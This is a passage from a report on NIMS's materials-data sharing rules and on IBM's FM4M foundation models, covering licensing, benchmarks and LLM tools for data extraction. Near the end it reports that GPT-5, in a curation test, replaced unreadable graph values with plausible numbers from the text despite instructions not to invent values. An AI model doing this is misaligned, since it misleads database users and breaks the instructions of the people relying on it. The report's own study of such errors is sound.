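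Shared instruments are easier to standardise than individual laboratories. The pipeline for ARIM, a MEXT programme, converts each instrument's output into standard formats such as CSV and stores the metadata under a predefined scheme. Projects can also agree on a common structure. *Designing a Unified Data Structure for Solid-Electrolyte Research Projects* (2025) describes a structure that builds records by joining standard units and links the resulting table to RDE. It could also suit other materials, but each field would have to agree to use it.

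NIMS now wants to make registration easier by letting laboratories save their data first and structure it later. More laboratories would probably take part, but they may have forgotten the details by the time they structure the data.

ARIM already has a delay of this kind. Its catalogue of shared data requires a composition, chemical formula or similar identification for each sample, and a summary and representative figure for each dataset (Matsunami, *マテリアル先端リサーチインフラ（ARIM）におけるデータ共用のためのデータカタログの設計と運用*). Staff check the entries and ask for missing information only after the data's private period ends, when the student who made the sample may already have graduated.

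### Who can see what

Demura argues that there are options between full openness and full secrecy. NIMS's middle course, which it calls "wide-area sharing", gives access to registered users in Japanese universities, industry and government, but not to the general public. It is one of five levels of access.

| Access | Who can use the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | Calculated data; selected benchmark data |
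| Free to view | Registered MatNavi users | Some of the NIMS databases |
| Paid | Customers with a licence | Some of the NIMS databases |
| Wide-area sharing | Approved users in Japan | Instrument data after the private period |
| Closed | The institution or company that holds them | Manufacturing know-how; data in nationally strategic fields |

Free viewing lets a chemist look up one polymer at a time, but it is of limited use for training a model, which requires thousands of records. Developers often collect these by scraping, which means using a program to copy a website's contents, but NIMS restricts this. Demura says it does so because bulk data have become valuable in themselves. People once used databases to look things up, but the same data can now train an AI system and give its owner a competitive advantage.

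### The ARIM data service

The main example of wide-area sharing is the ARIM data service. After a trial that began in December 2023, the paid service opened on 30 September 2025 with about 110,000 data items. MEXT expected to add several hundred thousand a year. According to ARIM's *Data Utilization*, anyone can search the summaries, but users have to register and accept the terms to download data.

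Access costs little:

| Annual licence | Public bodies and universities | Others, including companies |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 12,000 yen | 24,000 yen |
| Group of five or more | 60,000 yen | 120,000 yen |

Before the data reach this service, the team that produced them can keep them private for up to two years from the end of the financial year in which it used the instrument. This embargo gives the team time to publish or apply for a patent, and even ARIM's staff cannot look at the contents. Data measured in April 2026, for example, can stay under embargo until March 2029, because that financial year ends in March 2027. The team can ask for one more year.

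As of December 2026, data under the full embargo are therefore available only if the measurements date from March 2024 or earlier. The delay matters little for a general model, because a material's properties do not go out of date, but it matters more for a company that wants to follow a fast-moving field. A shorter embargo would help such companies, but researchers might register less data or use other instruments.

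A team can also choose to make its data fully open after the embargo, if it has already published the main results.

### Who would own a trained model?

NIMS brought its terms for data from the MEXT programme into force in November 2023. Users may work with the data only for academic purposes or research and development, and they cannot sell the data or pass them on to anyone who is not a named user. They may, however, publish, transfer or sell the "deliverables" they make with the data, which include AI models as well as papers, products and services. NIMS claims no rights in these deliverables.

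A company could therefore buy a licence and train a model that predicts coercivity from deposition settings. It would own the model and could sell it. A guideline for the same MEXT programme, revised in April 2024, confirms that both the code and the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) are deliverables. This is compatible with the statement on ARIM's website that sharing is "non-commercial", which refers to the data.

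A company may not use its rights to obstruct NIMS, the other institutions or the people who registered the data, for example by acting as a patent troll. It also may not publish a database that largely reproduces the original or from which users could easily recover it. This second limit could become a problem for generative models, which sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. By definition, a deliverable must either contain none of the licensed data or meet further conditions, such as adding new scientific or technical value. The guideline accepts trained models in general but has no test for how much of the data a model may have memorised.

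These terms cover only the ARIM data, so they are not evidence that a company may train models on PoLyInfo, AtomWork-Adv or Kinzoku. NIMS can change the terms with a month's notice, so the generous rule on models may not last.

### Training inside NIMS's own system

NIMS also provides access to data through pinax, a cloud system for data analysis and machine learning that it opened on 23 December 2025. University and company researchers in Japan can apply to use it free of charge. They get a virtual desktop with computing power and standard software, and can combine NIMS data with their own. According to NIMS's *データ解析と機械学習のプレイグラウンド「pinax」サービスを開始* (2025), they can train models on the NIMS data but cannot download the data.

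The system also records which data and steps went into a model. It displays this history as a network, with data, models and results as points and their relationships as lines. Users can keep their work within a group, share it with other groups or open it to everyone on pinax.

The developers demonstrated this on the hardness of steel and the thermal conductivity of polymers, according to NIMS (2026). One of their examples used transfer learning, in which a model trained for one task becomes the starting point for another. Any error in the first dataset can affect the second model. STAM Methods quotes the lead developer, Satoshi Minamoto, as saying that pinax makes each step of such a process traceable.

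For a partnership such as the one with IBM, these records could help establish which data contributed to a model. But the launch announcement includes no rule on whether users may take a finished model out of pinax and sell it, and no figure for the computing power available. Pinax may be suitable only for adjusting small models, which takes much less computing power than training a large foundation model.

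### Sharing a model while protecting the data

Companies hold data that NIMS lacks, especially on production, but they are unlikely to put it in a shared database that competitors can search. In its June recommendations to MEXT and other ministries, the expert council proposes a system to get around this.

The shared platform would hold experimental data, calculations and descriptions of what the data mean. Developers would use it to train a foundation model. Each company would then adapt the model to its own equipment and processes, creating what the council calls an "edge model", and use it to compete. Companies would also conceal, anonymise and structure some of their operating data, then add them to the platform to improve the shared model. A company's access could depend on how much data or money it had contributed.

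A steelmaker, for example, might take a shared model that predicts strength from composition and heat treatment. It could adjust the model with records from its own furnaces, which run slightly differently from those in a laboratory. Competitors would benefit from anything the steelmaker returned to the platform, but would not get the furnace records.

The council wants to protect the data through confidential computing, which lets a computer work on data without revealing them to its operator. It does not specify a technique. One option is to split each number into parts that are meaningless on their own. Suppose three companies use furnace temperatures of 900, 950 and 1,000°C and want to know the average. Each splits its temperature into three random-looking numbers and sends one to each of three servers. The first company might send 4,212, −7,530 and 4,218, which add up to 900. Each server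 adds the three numbers it receives and publishes the total. The totals add up to 2,850, so the average is 950°C, and no server has received any company's actual temperature.

Training a neural network this way takes a huge number of such operations, so it is much slower than ordinary training. Decrypting the data only inside a sealed part of a processor is faster, but the companies must trust the maker of the chip.

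With either technique, the result itself can still reveal something. In the example, the first company can subtract its own 900 from 2,850 and learn that the other two temperatures add up to 1,950. A trained model can leak information in a similar way. Anonymising materials data is also difficult, because an unusual alloy may identify its maker. The council's design is sensible, but it is not yet clear that companies would trust it with their most valuable data. IBM's Takeda told the council that many materials makers considered the very idea of openness a poor fit for their field.

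### Should the data be open?

The practical argument for openness is that closed data make people repeat work. *Search, reuse and sharing of research data in materials science and engineering* gives the example of Suhr, who moved from mathematics into granular materials in 2014 and found only processed results in the literature. The raw data were unavailable, so new experiments had to be planned, run and paid for. *Community action on FAIR data will fuel a revolution in materials research* (Brinson, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) calls data arguably the most important product of materials research. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet these standards without being free to everyone, and ARIM aims for FAIR data under a paid licence.

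Only organisations founded in Japan can license ARIM data, and their named users must count as residents under Japan's foreign exchange law. These terms make it harder for outsiders to check results. If a Japanese team trains a model on these data and publishes it, a reviewer in Germany can test the model but cannot examine all of its training data, so errors in the data may persist for longer.

The argument for restricting access is that Japan pays for the instruments and for structuring the data, but foreign companies with more computing power could be the first to profit if NIMS released everything. The Cabinet Office noted in a May 2026 progress report on research data that global publishers and IT companies are starting to treat such data as a business. Demura also sees growing international competition over materials data and describes the data as a strategic resource.

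The fee and the registration mainly let NIMS control who has the data and, because users must also report on their work each year, find out how the data are used. Income is clearly not the main reason for the restrictions. Covering ARIM's regular budget of 2.2 billion yen for the 2025 financial year would take about 92,000 single licences at the full price, around 15 times the number of RDE users.

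The middle course seems justified for new instrument data, because few researchers would register unpublished results if competitors could download them immediately. It is harder to justify for older data that no longer support anyone's unpublished work. The restriction is also less strict than it looks, because a licensed user may publish a trained model for anyone to download, so much of the data's value could leave Japan even if the data stay there. NIMS could restrict models too, but companies would then have less reason to use the service.

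### What this means for IBM

In the joint release, NIMS names PoLyInfo, AtomWork-Adv, Kinzoku and RDE, but only as examples of its existing work.

IBM Japan could probably license ARIM data under the standard terms, like any other company founded in Japan. It would own the models it trained on the data and could share them with its American parent, subject to export controls. It could not send the data itself to IBM researchers in the United States.

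Under the ARIM terms, joint research with NIMS requires a separate contract that would set the conditions of use and the ownership of the results. The rule that users own their models would therefore not automatically apply to a NIMS–IBM project. NIMS also could not offer IBM everything in RDE on its own, because some of the rights belong to other institutions or to the researchers who registered the data. To use data still under embargo, IBM would need the agreement of the team that made the measurements.

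## How do IBM's foundation models for materials work, and how well?

FM4M, IBM's family of foundation models for materials, converts chemical structures into lists of numbers, from which a smaller program can predict properties. Most of the models are for small molecules. In independent tests in 2025 and 2026, IBM's molecular models did no better than features that ordinary chemistry software computes by fixed rules, and one of them did much worse. IBM also has a crystal model and a polymer model, which are closer to the data NIMS holds, but there is less evidence of how well they work.

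### How a molecule becomes input

Lactic acid, the acid in sour milk, is the building block of polylactic acid, a common bioplastic. In SMILES, a widely used text notation for molecules, lactic acid is `CC(O)C(=O)O`.

Each letter stands for an atom, here carbon or oxygen. Parentheses enclose side branches, and "=" marks a double bond. The string leaves out hydrogen atoms because software can work out where they go. It describes a chain of three carbons, with one oxygen on the second carbon and two on the third.

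The same molecule has several correct SMILES strings, such as `OC(C)C(=O)O`, so developers usually convert them to a standard form first. If a model that designs molecules leaves out one parenthesis, its output is not a valid SMILES string. In SELFIES, a newer notation, any sequence of symbols gives a valid molecule, but the strings are harder for people to read. Lactic acid becomes `[C][C][Branch1][C][O][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]`, where the `[C]` right after each branch marker gives the branch's length instead of standing for carbon.

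A graph represents a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as lines. The graph of lactic acid, leaving out hydrogens, has six points and five lines. A graph neural network starts with a few numbers for each atom, such as its element and charge, and repeatedly combines them with the numbers of the neighbouring atoms. After two rounds, the numbers for the middle carbon depend on all six atoms. The network then adds up or averages the atoms' numbers to get one list for the whole molecule.

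Text and graphs record which atoms share a bond, and 3D coordinates add where the atoms are in space. Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) explain in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning* that most molecular models do without 3D shapes because the shapes take a lot of computation to find, and sometimes can't be computed. Crystal models usually need 3D coordinates. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both pure carbon and differ only in how their atoms are arranged. The input for a crystal is the dimensions of one repeating cell and the position of each atom in it.

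### Training SMI-TED

SMI-TED is IBM's best-documented model for SMILES text. IBM trained it on 91 million molecules from PubChem, a public American database. The SMILES strings for these molecules contain about 4 billion tokens (the small pieces into which the software splits each string), or about 44 per molecule. The model has 289 million parameters, and its encoder has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 2,993 tokens, according to *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

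One of its two training tasks is to fill in blanks. In `CC(O)C(=O)O`, the training program might hide the "=". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the model was:

L = −(1/m) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

Here m is the number of hidden tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A hidden "=" adds 0.22 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the model gave it 0.1. The program then changes all the parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of molecules.

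The blank in this example has more than one chemically valid answer. Filling it with "C" would give an alcohol with three OH groups. The model can still reach a low loss, because acid groups like the one in lactic acid are common in PubChem. It therefore learns which structures chemists tend to make and record. The task contains no information about how those structures melt, conduct or break.

The second task is to rebuild the whole string. The encoder turns each token into 768 numbers, which together form a table, X. It then compresses the table into a single list of 768 numbers, z, and a decoder has to reproduce the SMILES string from z. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* gives the compression step as:

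z = LayerNorm(GELU(XW₁ + b₁))W₂

Training sets the values of W₁, b₁ and W₂. GELU is a smooth function that damps negative numbers, and LayerNorm rescales the result. If the decoder succeeds, z must contain the complete structure as written, but a property may still be hard to predict from z.

*SMI-TED* (Brazil et al., 2025) reports some useful order in these lists even before fine-tuning. Nitrogen-containing molecules with high HOMO energies, which means their most loosely held electrons come off easily, formed a cluster. The SMI-TED model also scored better than a model without a decoder on a standard index of cluster quality.

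Lactic acid exists in two mirror-image forms, written `C[C@H](O)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](O)C(=O)O`. *Physics-Embedded Machine Learning Model for Phase Equilibrium Prediction in Multicomponent Systems*, a paper by outside users of SMI-TED, reports that the model does not capture this difference effectively because IBM removed marks such as `@` and `@@` when preparing the training data. The outside users added a second language model to compensate. The difference matters for plastics because polylactic acid made from only one of the forms can crystallise and melts at about 175°C, while a random mixture of the two stays glassy and softens at about 60°C.

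### Adapting the model to one property

Suppose a laboratory has measured how well 300 molecules dissolve in water. A developer attaches a small network, called a head, which turns z into one predicted value. The new loss is the average squared error:

L = (1/n) × Σ (predicted value − measured value)²

The developer can keep SMI-TED frozen and train only the head, or adjust the whole model. *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models* (2025) adjusted all of SMI-TED on its refrigerant data. This gives the model more freedom to adapt, but with 300 measurements for 289 million parameters, it also clearly increases the risk of overfitting, in which a model memorises its few examples, including measurement errors, and does badly on new ones.

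An easier option is IBM's toolkit, FM4M-Kit, which takes the list of numbers from any of several models and passes it to XGBoost, a standard program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A chemist can try this through a web page without writing code.

### Joining several models

FM4M is a set of separate models, each with its own kind of input. IBM's GitHub repository describes these among others:

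| Model | Input | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| SMI-TED and SMI-SSED | SMILES | 91 million molecules |
| SELFIES-TED | SELFIES | About 1 billion molecules |
| MHG-GED | Molecular graphs | About 1.34 million molecules |
| SMILESDFT-CLIP | SMILES and 3D maps of electron density | 855,000 molecules |
| POS-EGNN | 3D positions of atoms, including in crystals | 1.4 million structures |

A newer model, which IBM researchers describe in *STR-Bamba*, accepts several text notations, including chemical names and formulas.

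One way to combine models is a mixture of experts. A small network called the gate scores each expert for the molecule in question, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. The combined output is a weighted sum:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

E₁(x) is the first expert's output for molecule x, and g₁ is its weight. Experts outside the top k have a weight of zero, so the computer does not need to run them.

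Suppose three experts predict a melting point. The SMILES expert predicts 140°C, the SELFIES expert 120°C and the graph expert 150°C. The gate scores them 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, and k is 2, so it excludes the SELFIES expert, which has the lowest score. Each remaining expert's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of both exponentials. The SMILES expert's weight is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the graph expert. The combined prediction is 0.73 × 140 + 0.27 × 150, or about 143°C.

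MoL-MoE, IBM's main system of this type, has 12 experts, four each for SMILES, SELFIES and graphs, and uses four or six at a time. Unlike the system in the example, it combines the experts' internal lists of numbers instead of their finished predictions. According to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), the SMILES part is SMI-TED. Soares, Priyadarsini and colleagues report in *Multi-View Mixture-of-Experts for Predicting Molecular Properties* that MoL-MoE beat the best earlier methods on all nine datasets they tried. They also found that the gate relied on different representations for different tasks.

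All three representations describe the same list of atoms and bonds, so combining them adds little new information about the molecule. Any gain therefore probably comes from averaging out the individual models' errors. Adding 3D structure or processing conditions would be a bigger step.

### IBM's figures for scale

In December 2025 IBM's Takeda described FM4M to the Japanese government's expert council as among the world's largest. He gave IBM's own figures of several billion training samples, several billion parameters, several hundred thousand hours of processor time and over 500,000 total downloads.

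The parameter count is plausible. IBM offers a version of SMI-TED with eight experts of 289 million parameters each, for a total of 2.3 billion. The training sets in the table add up to only about 1.1 billion molecules and structures, so the larger sample count may include unpublished models or repeated molecules. For example, IBM trained SELFIES-TED on several strings for the same molecule, and each string could count as a sample.

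Some competing models are similar in size to FM4M or larger. ChemFM, which Praski and colleagues tested, has a version with 3 billion parameters. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (October 2025) introduced MIST, a family of molecular models with up to ten times the parameters and data of earlier work.

The downloads show that people are interested in the models, but not how many people use them, since one user or an automated script can download the same file many times. Hugging Face, the site where IBM publishes the models, does not count downloads for POS-EGNN.

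### What MoleculeNet measures

MoleculeNet is a public collection of datasets for testing predictions about molecules. Most papers on molecular AI report scores on some of it, which makes the papers easier to compare. The datasets include:

- ESOL, on how well compounds dissolve in water;
- Tox21, on whether compounds disturb biological processes linked to toxicity;
- HIV, on whether compounds stop the virus from copying itself;
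- BACE, on whether compounds block an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease;
- QM7 and QM9, on energies and other quantities that chemists calculate with quantum mechanics.

Researchers usually score yes-or-no predictions by the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100. For quantities such as solubility, they report the typical size of the error.

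Brazil et al. write that SMI-TED achieved state-of-the-art results on several benchmark datasets. How much this means depends on the competitors, and a method much older than these models is a strong competitor.

### Independent tests against fingerprints

A molecular fingerprint records which small fragments a molecule contains. To make the common type, called ECFP or Morgan, software starts at each atom and notes what lies within one bond, then within two. In lactic acid, it would find fragments such as "a carbon attached to an OH group, a CH₃ group and another carbon". It assigns each fragment a position in a long row of numbers and marks the positions of the fragments it finds. The method needs no training, and an ordinary laptop can process thousands of molecules in seconds. Chemists often add descriptors, computed quantities such as molecular weight or an estimate of how oily the molecule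 is.

Ben Hicham, Rittig and colleagues (2026) tested SMI-TED most directly, in *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties*. They fed different features into the same two general-purpose prediction programs, TabPFN and TabICL, and ran them on 58 tasks, mostly from drug research. The table shows the number of tasks on which each combination was the best method or statistically tied for best.

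| Features | With TabPFN | With TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| CheMeleon (a pre-trained graph model) | 50 | 43 |
| Mordred descriptors | 39 | 22 |
| RDKit descriptors | 33 | 32 |
| Morgan fingerprints | 13 | 8 |
| SMI-TED | 3 | 4 |

Of the 24 methods that Ben Hicham and colleagues rank across all tasks, the two that use SMI-TED came 22nd and 23rd. Both used it frozen, so full fine-tuning might have given better results. The missing mirror-image information may also have hurt SMI-TED, since the two mirror-image forms of a drug can act very differently in the body. But FM4M-Kit supplies its users with frozen features, and frozen CheMeleon did very well under the same conditions.

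Praski and colleagues compared 28 models, 24 of them neural networks, on 25 datasets. They left out SMI-TED but included MoLFormer, an earlier IBM model that also learned by filling in blanks in SMILES. MoLFormer's average AUROC was 79.80 per cent, against 79.95 for the ECFP fingerprint, and they found the two practically equal in a statistical test. Most of the networks did worse than ECFP. Only CheMeleon, at 81.17, did better, and on 11 further datasets its lead was no longer certain. A new model can therefore beat many other neural networks and still do worse than a fingerprint, which may partly explain why developers' claims and outside tests differ so much.

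Sieben and Zimmermann (October 2026) reported similar results on 64 datasets in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?* XGBoost with fingerprints and 217 descriptors performed best overall, ahead of MoLFormer, SELFIES-TED and the text-based models they had trained themselves.

They tested what pre-training contributes to their own models. In one experiment, they pre-trained on English Wikipedia articles, cut to the same lengths as SMILES strings, instead of molecules. On several tasks, this gave much of the benefit of real molecules. Part of the benefit of filling in blanks therefore comes from better starting values for the parameters and from simple statistics about sequences. Real SMILES strings mattered for some tasks, such as BACE and Tox21. Increasing the number of molecules from 8 million to 100 million brought no reliable gain.

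Sieben and Zimmermann found that pre-training worked best when the model predicted descriptors instead of hidden tokens. When they shuffled the descriptors so that each molecule had the wrong values, the model became worse than an untrained one, so the benefit here clearly came from the link between structure and property. CheMeleon also learned by predicting descriptors, as did the three other networks that ranked above ECFP in the comparison by Praski and colleagues.

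Frozen features may understate what IBM's models can do. Sieben and Zimmermann found no improvement from fully fine-tuning their best models, but those were not IBM's. This limitation matters less for a materials laboratory with a few hundred measurements, because full fine-tuning is riskiest with so little data. For predicting properties of small molecules, the evidence favours starting with fingerprints and descriptors and using an IBM model only if it does better on the same data. The tests did not cover generating new molecules, which fingerprints cannot do.

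### What a high score shows about unfamiliar materials

Praski and colleagues used scaffold splits throughout. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same ring framework in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested on frameworks it has not seen. This is stricter than the simplest method, holding back molecules at random, which is often too easy because chemists tend to make many variants of one structure and the test molecules then have close relatives in the training set.

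Even here, the test molecules are mostly drug-like compounds measured in the same way as the training molecules. A good score is therefore evidence that a model will do well on similar compounds, but it is only weak evidence about a polymer film and no evidence about steel.

Materials researchers also often want a record value, which is especially hard to predict. XGBoost combines decision trees, whose outputs are learned from the training examples, so it can hardly predict anything beyond the range of those examples. If the best polymer in the training data withstands 250°C, XGBoost will not predict 320°C for a new one, however good the input features are. It may still rank that polymer near the top, which can be enough for researchers to make it.

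Another problem is that when good materials are rare, most of a model's selections can be wrong. Suppose 100 of a million candidates are good, and a model correctly identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly selects 1 per cent of the bad ones. It selects 90 good candidates and about 10,000 bad ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its selections are good. That is still about 90 times the success rate of choosing at random. Such a model would be very useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of samples a week, but frustrating to one that can test five a month.

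### Crystals and alloys

NIMS is strongest in inorganic crystals, metals and polymers, but SMI-TED and most of the rest of FM4M were not built for crystals or metals. SMILES has no practical way to describe the endlessly repeating structure of a crystal, or a metal in which all the atoms share their electrons.

POS-EGNN is the FM4M model that can process crystals. According to IBM Research's *Position-based Equivariant Graph Neural Network (pos-egnn)*, the model was trained on 1.4 million samples from the public MPtrj dataset to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, the forces on the atoms and the stress in the material. "Equivariant" means that rotating the crystal rotates the predicted forces with it. The training values come from density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave, so the model's predictions also include that method's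 errors.

A researcher can use such a model to simulate how atoms move. The program computes the forces on the atoms, moves each one a tiny distance, and repeats. The researcher can also use the model to find a proposed crystal's lowest-energy shape and check whether the crystal would be stable. Density functional theory can do the same, but far more slowly.

The 1.4 million samples have limited variety because they include about ten snapshots of each crystal. *Equivariant Interatomic Potentials without Tensor Products* (2026) describes MPtrj as a record of nearly 160,000 inorganic crystals as their atoms settle into stable positions. The same paper introduces Geodite-MP, a model trained on MPtrj that achieves competitive accuracy on Matbench Discovery, a test of how well models identify stable crystals. IBM Research gives no benchmark scores on its page for POS-EGNN. Other groups now train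 on larger datasets. *Fast and Accurate Foundation Potentials with Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* presents models trained on the largest open materials datasets, with leading speed and accuracy on community benchmarks.

NIMS therefore has no published reason to prefer POS-EGNN to these alternatives. NIMS could easily compare them itself, because IBM has published POS-EGNN's weights and anyone can run the model on the same benchmark.

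Alloys are harder for all of these models. A perfect crystal is one small cell repeated, but in many alloys different elements occupy the same kind of site at random, so a simulation needs a much larger cell. An alloy's strength also depends on grains and particles that contain billions of atoms, which vary with how the metal was heated and cooled.

Time is an even greater obstacle, because each step of an atomic simulation covers only about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a 10,000-hour creep test would take about 4 × 10²² steps, so no model of forces between atoms will predict creep life by simulating the whole test. For NIMS's measured data on metals, a more promising approach is to put composition, heat treatment and test conditions in a table and use a program designed for tables, such as TabPFN, which IBM did not make. TabPFN needs no new training for each task.

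### Polymers

Polymers are a better fit because they consist of molecular units that chemists can write as text. But an ordinary SMILES string doesn't fully describe a polymer, since a sample contains chains of different lengths, and a copolymer combines two or more units in varying proportions and orders.

Soares, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Encoder-Decoder Polymer-Based Foundation Model*, created a new notation for polymers, the serialized polymer graph, and trained a model called SPG-TED289M on 1 million samples, with a vocabulary of 2,407 tokens. They tested it on properties such as glass transition temperature (where a hard plastic turns soft), gas permeability, refractive index and ionic conductivity. They report state-of-the-art results in most areas, on a par with models built for specific tasks. Many of these properties matter to companies that make membranes, lenses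 or batteries, so this model is probably IBM's best match for NIMS's polymer database, PoLyInfo. In mid-2026 IBM's GitHub repository did not list it among the supported models, so NIMS might need IBM's help to use it.

Simple methods also work well here. Ben Hicham and colleagues computed descriptors from only the SMILES of each polymer's repeating unit and gave them to TabPFN. For three electronic properties, the predictions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation between polymers (R² of 0.92 or 0.93). The method matched or beat the best published methods on several properties.

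For a polymer's tendency to crystallise, however, R² was only about 0.4. This may be because the repeating unit leaves out much of what controls crystallisation, such as chain length and, in polymers like polylactic acid, the order of mirror-image units. How a sample cools also affects how much of it crystallises. A larger model would not help if its input lacks this information.

### What adaptation would take

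NIMS and IBM would first have to translate PoLyInfo entries into IBM's polymer notation, including the proportions in copolymers. Crystal structures from AtomWork-Adv are closer to what POS-EGNN already accepts. But the model predicts energies and forces, so predicting a measured property, such as thermal conductivity, would require fine-tuning on structures paired with their measured values.

The models would also need the recipe as an input, but neither SMI-TED nor POS-EGNN accepts settings such as the temperature and pressure at which a film was made. FM4M's modular design would in principle let developers train a separate expert on processing conditions and use the gate to combine it with the others. Takeda presents the ease of adding models as one of FM4M's advantages. Training the new expert would still require many samples for which RDE holds both the recipe and the result.

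NIMS's data could also be useful for pre-training. Sieben and Zimmermann got their best results by training on computed properties that were available for every molecule. When they used experimental results with many gaps instead, the model performed worse than an untrained one. If the same is true of materials, NIMS's systematic measurements and calculations would be a better starting point than its much larger but patchier collection of laboratory files. Nobody has shown this yet, but an early joint study could test it.

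NIMS could test IBM's model by holding back a whole family of polymers, such as all the polyimides, and having the model predict their glass transition temperatures. For a fair comparison, TabPFN with ordinary descriptors would make the same predictions from the same training data. A few researchers could do this in weeks, and the result would be better evidence for or against IBM's model than another MoleculeNet score.

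## What would language models and agents do in materials research?

Language models could extract data from papers and patents, answer researchers' questions using other software, and help run experiments. NIMS researchers have built tools for all three, and IBM sells an agent that answers questions and makes plans. The evidence for the data extraction tools is promising but limited, since it comes from 11 patents and one paper. The best-supported results come from NIMS's autonomous laboratories, which mostly used a statistical method called Bayesian optimisation rather than language models.

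### Reading patents

Magnets of neodymium, iron and boron are strong enough to make motors smaller, but they weaken when hot. Companies describe many of their attempts to improve them in patents. In 2023 Ishii and Oka reported in *Examination of Automatic Magnetic Data Extraction from Scientific Documents* that their software had collected 2,457 coercivity values from 120 US patents, mainly from tables. The recipes are harder to collect because they are in the prose. A patent may also describe one sample in full and the next as made "in the same way as Example 1", so part of the second recipe can be pages away.

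Oka and Ishii, in *Materials Development with LLM (II)*, gave this job to Gemma 2, an LLM from Google that anyone can download. They used a small version with 9 billion parameters, which ran on two graphics processors. Their longer abstract, in JSAP's *23 合同セッションN「インフォマティクス応用」（ポスター）* (2025), a collection from the Japan Society of Applied Physics, explains the procedure. The model could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, so they gave it one section of a patent at a time, and only sections on how the samples were made. For each section they asked for three things:

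- the manufacturing conditions, as numbers with units under fixed labels such as "sinter-temp";
- the chemical composition;
- the name of any earlier example whose method the section repeats.

If the model named an earlier example, the program copied the data from there.

Oka and Ishii report an F1 score of 0.72, against 0.53 for their previous system of hand-written rules and older machine learning. F1 combines precision (P), the share of extracted values that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the values in the text that the system finds:

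F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a text contains 98 values, and a system extracts 80, of which 64 are correct. Its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.65 and its F1 is 0.72. Oka and Ishii give only the combined score, so the errors could be mostly wrong values or mostly missing ones. Wrong values are worse for a database, because users can see a gap. The copying step could also spread a mistake in Example 1 to every later example that refers to it.

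They attribute the improvement to the LLM's ability to find the relevant passage among several sentences. Their old system had to classify each sentence first, and often got it wrong. The test covered only 11 patents, so the exact score could easily change on a larger set, but the gap between the two systems is large. In a follow-up, *Materials Development with LLM (III)*, Oka and Ishii moved on to scientific articles with Gemma 3, which can also process images. The model first lists all the samples in an article, then finds the conditions and properties of each, and finally extracts data from scatter plots. They give no accuracy figure for this version.

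### Reading papers

Yukari Katsura of NIMS leads a project called Starrydata, which collects experimental data from published graphs. Its curators trace the curves with semi-automatic software and record which sample each curve belongs to. Katsura, Mato and colleagues (2025) write in *Development of LLM-assisted data curation tools for the Starrydata materials science database* that describing the samples takes longer than tracing the curves. A curator has to work out what each sample contains and how it was made and measured. This takes expertise, and few people who have it will tolerate such monotonous work.

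Katsura and her colleagues built two tools to help. With the simpler one, a curator pastes in a paper's abstract and methods section, an LLM suggests an entry for each database field, and the curator accepts or rejects the suggestions. The time saved depends on how much the curator trusts the model. One trained curator reread the whole paper to check every suggestion and worked hardly any faster.

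The more ambitious tool turns a whole paper into structured data. In a demonstration with GPT-5, it took 3 minutes 48 seconds to process a paper about Heusler alloys that convert heat into electricity. It listed seven samples where human curators had recorded three, although Katsura and colleagues note that three of the extra entries could count as the same samples.

They report that 331 of the 359 extracted entries (92.2 per cent) were completely correct and about 20 more were partly correct. However, this was a single paper, and the checker was another LLM, Claude Opus 4.1, which may miss some of the same things as GPT-5. They did not measure recall, because it depends on how much detail a curator wants.

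The checker found no errors in the text, formulas or experimental conditions. All the errors came from images, and they were of two kinds:

- *Lost prefixes.* GPT-5 missed the "μ" (micro) in units on the axes of graphs. It recorded microvolts per kelvin as volts per kelvin, which makes a value a million times too large. It also recorded resistivity in Ω m instead of μΩ cm, an error of a factor of 100 million.
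- *Substituted numbers.* Where GPT-5 could not make out the marks on an axis, it filled the field with measured values from the text, such as thermal conductivities of 4.1 and 6.7. The prompt had told it to leave unclear fields empty and never to invent compositions or values.

A program can easily catch a lost prefix by rejecting any value outside a plausible range. Substituted numbers are more dangerous in a database because they are real numbers from the right paper and so look plausible. Only someone who compares them with the graph will notice the error.

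GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not remove the legal obstacle. According to Katsura and colleagues, major publishers including Elsevier, Wiley and the American Chemical Society prohibited the use of AI tools on their journal content as of 2025. Libraries can buy licences for text mining, but these often forbid sending the text to a commercial model online. The tool is therefore meant only for open-access papers, and Starrydata does not accept its output into the shared database, in case a user has uploaded a paper without permission. Running a model on NIMS's own computers, as in the magnet work, would avoid sending text outside, but a publisher that bans all AI use could still object.

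### IBM's agent for materials developers

IBM Material DX is a consulting service as well as a piece of software. IBM describes it as support that starts with identifying a customer's problems and setting a strategy, and continues through connecting data to designing and introducing materials. Its technical core is an agent with a chat interface for people without IT training. In the slides that Takeda showed the government's expert council, the agent combines:

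- a database of patents and materials papers from several countries;
- an LLM with additional training on materials texts such as textbooks;
- an LLM that writes out the chemical reasons for a proposal step by step;
- IBM's FM4M models, with smaller models for particular properties.

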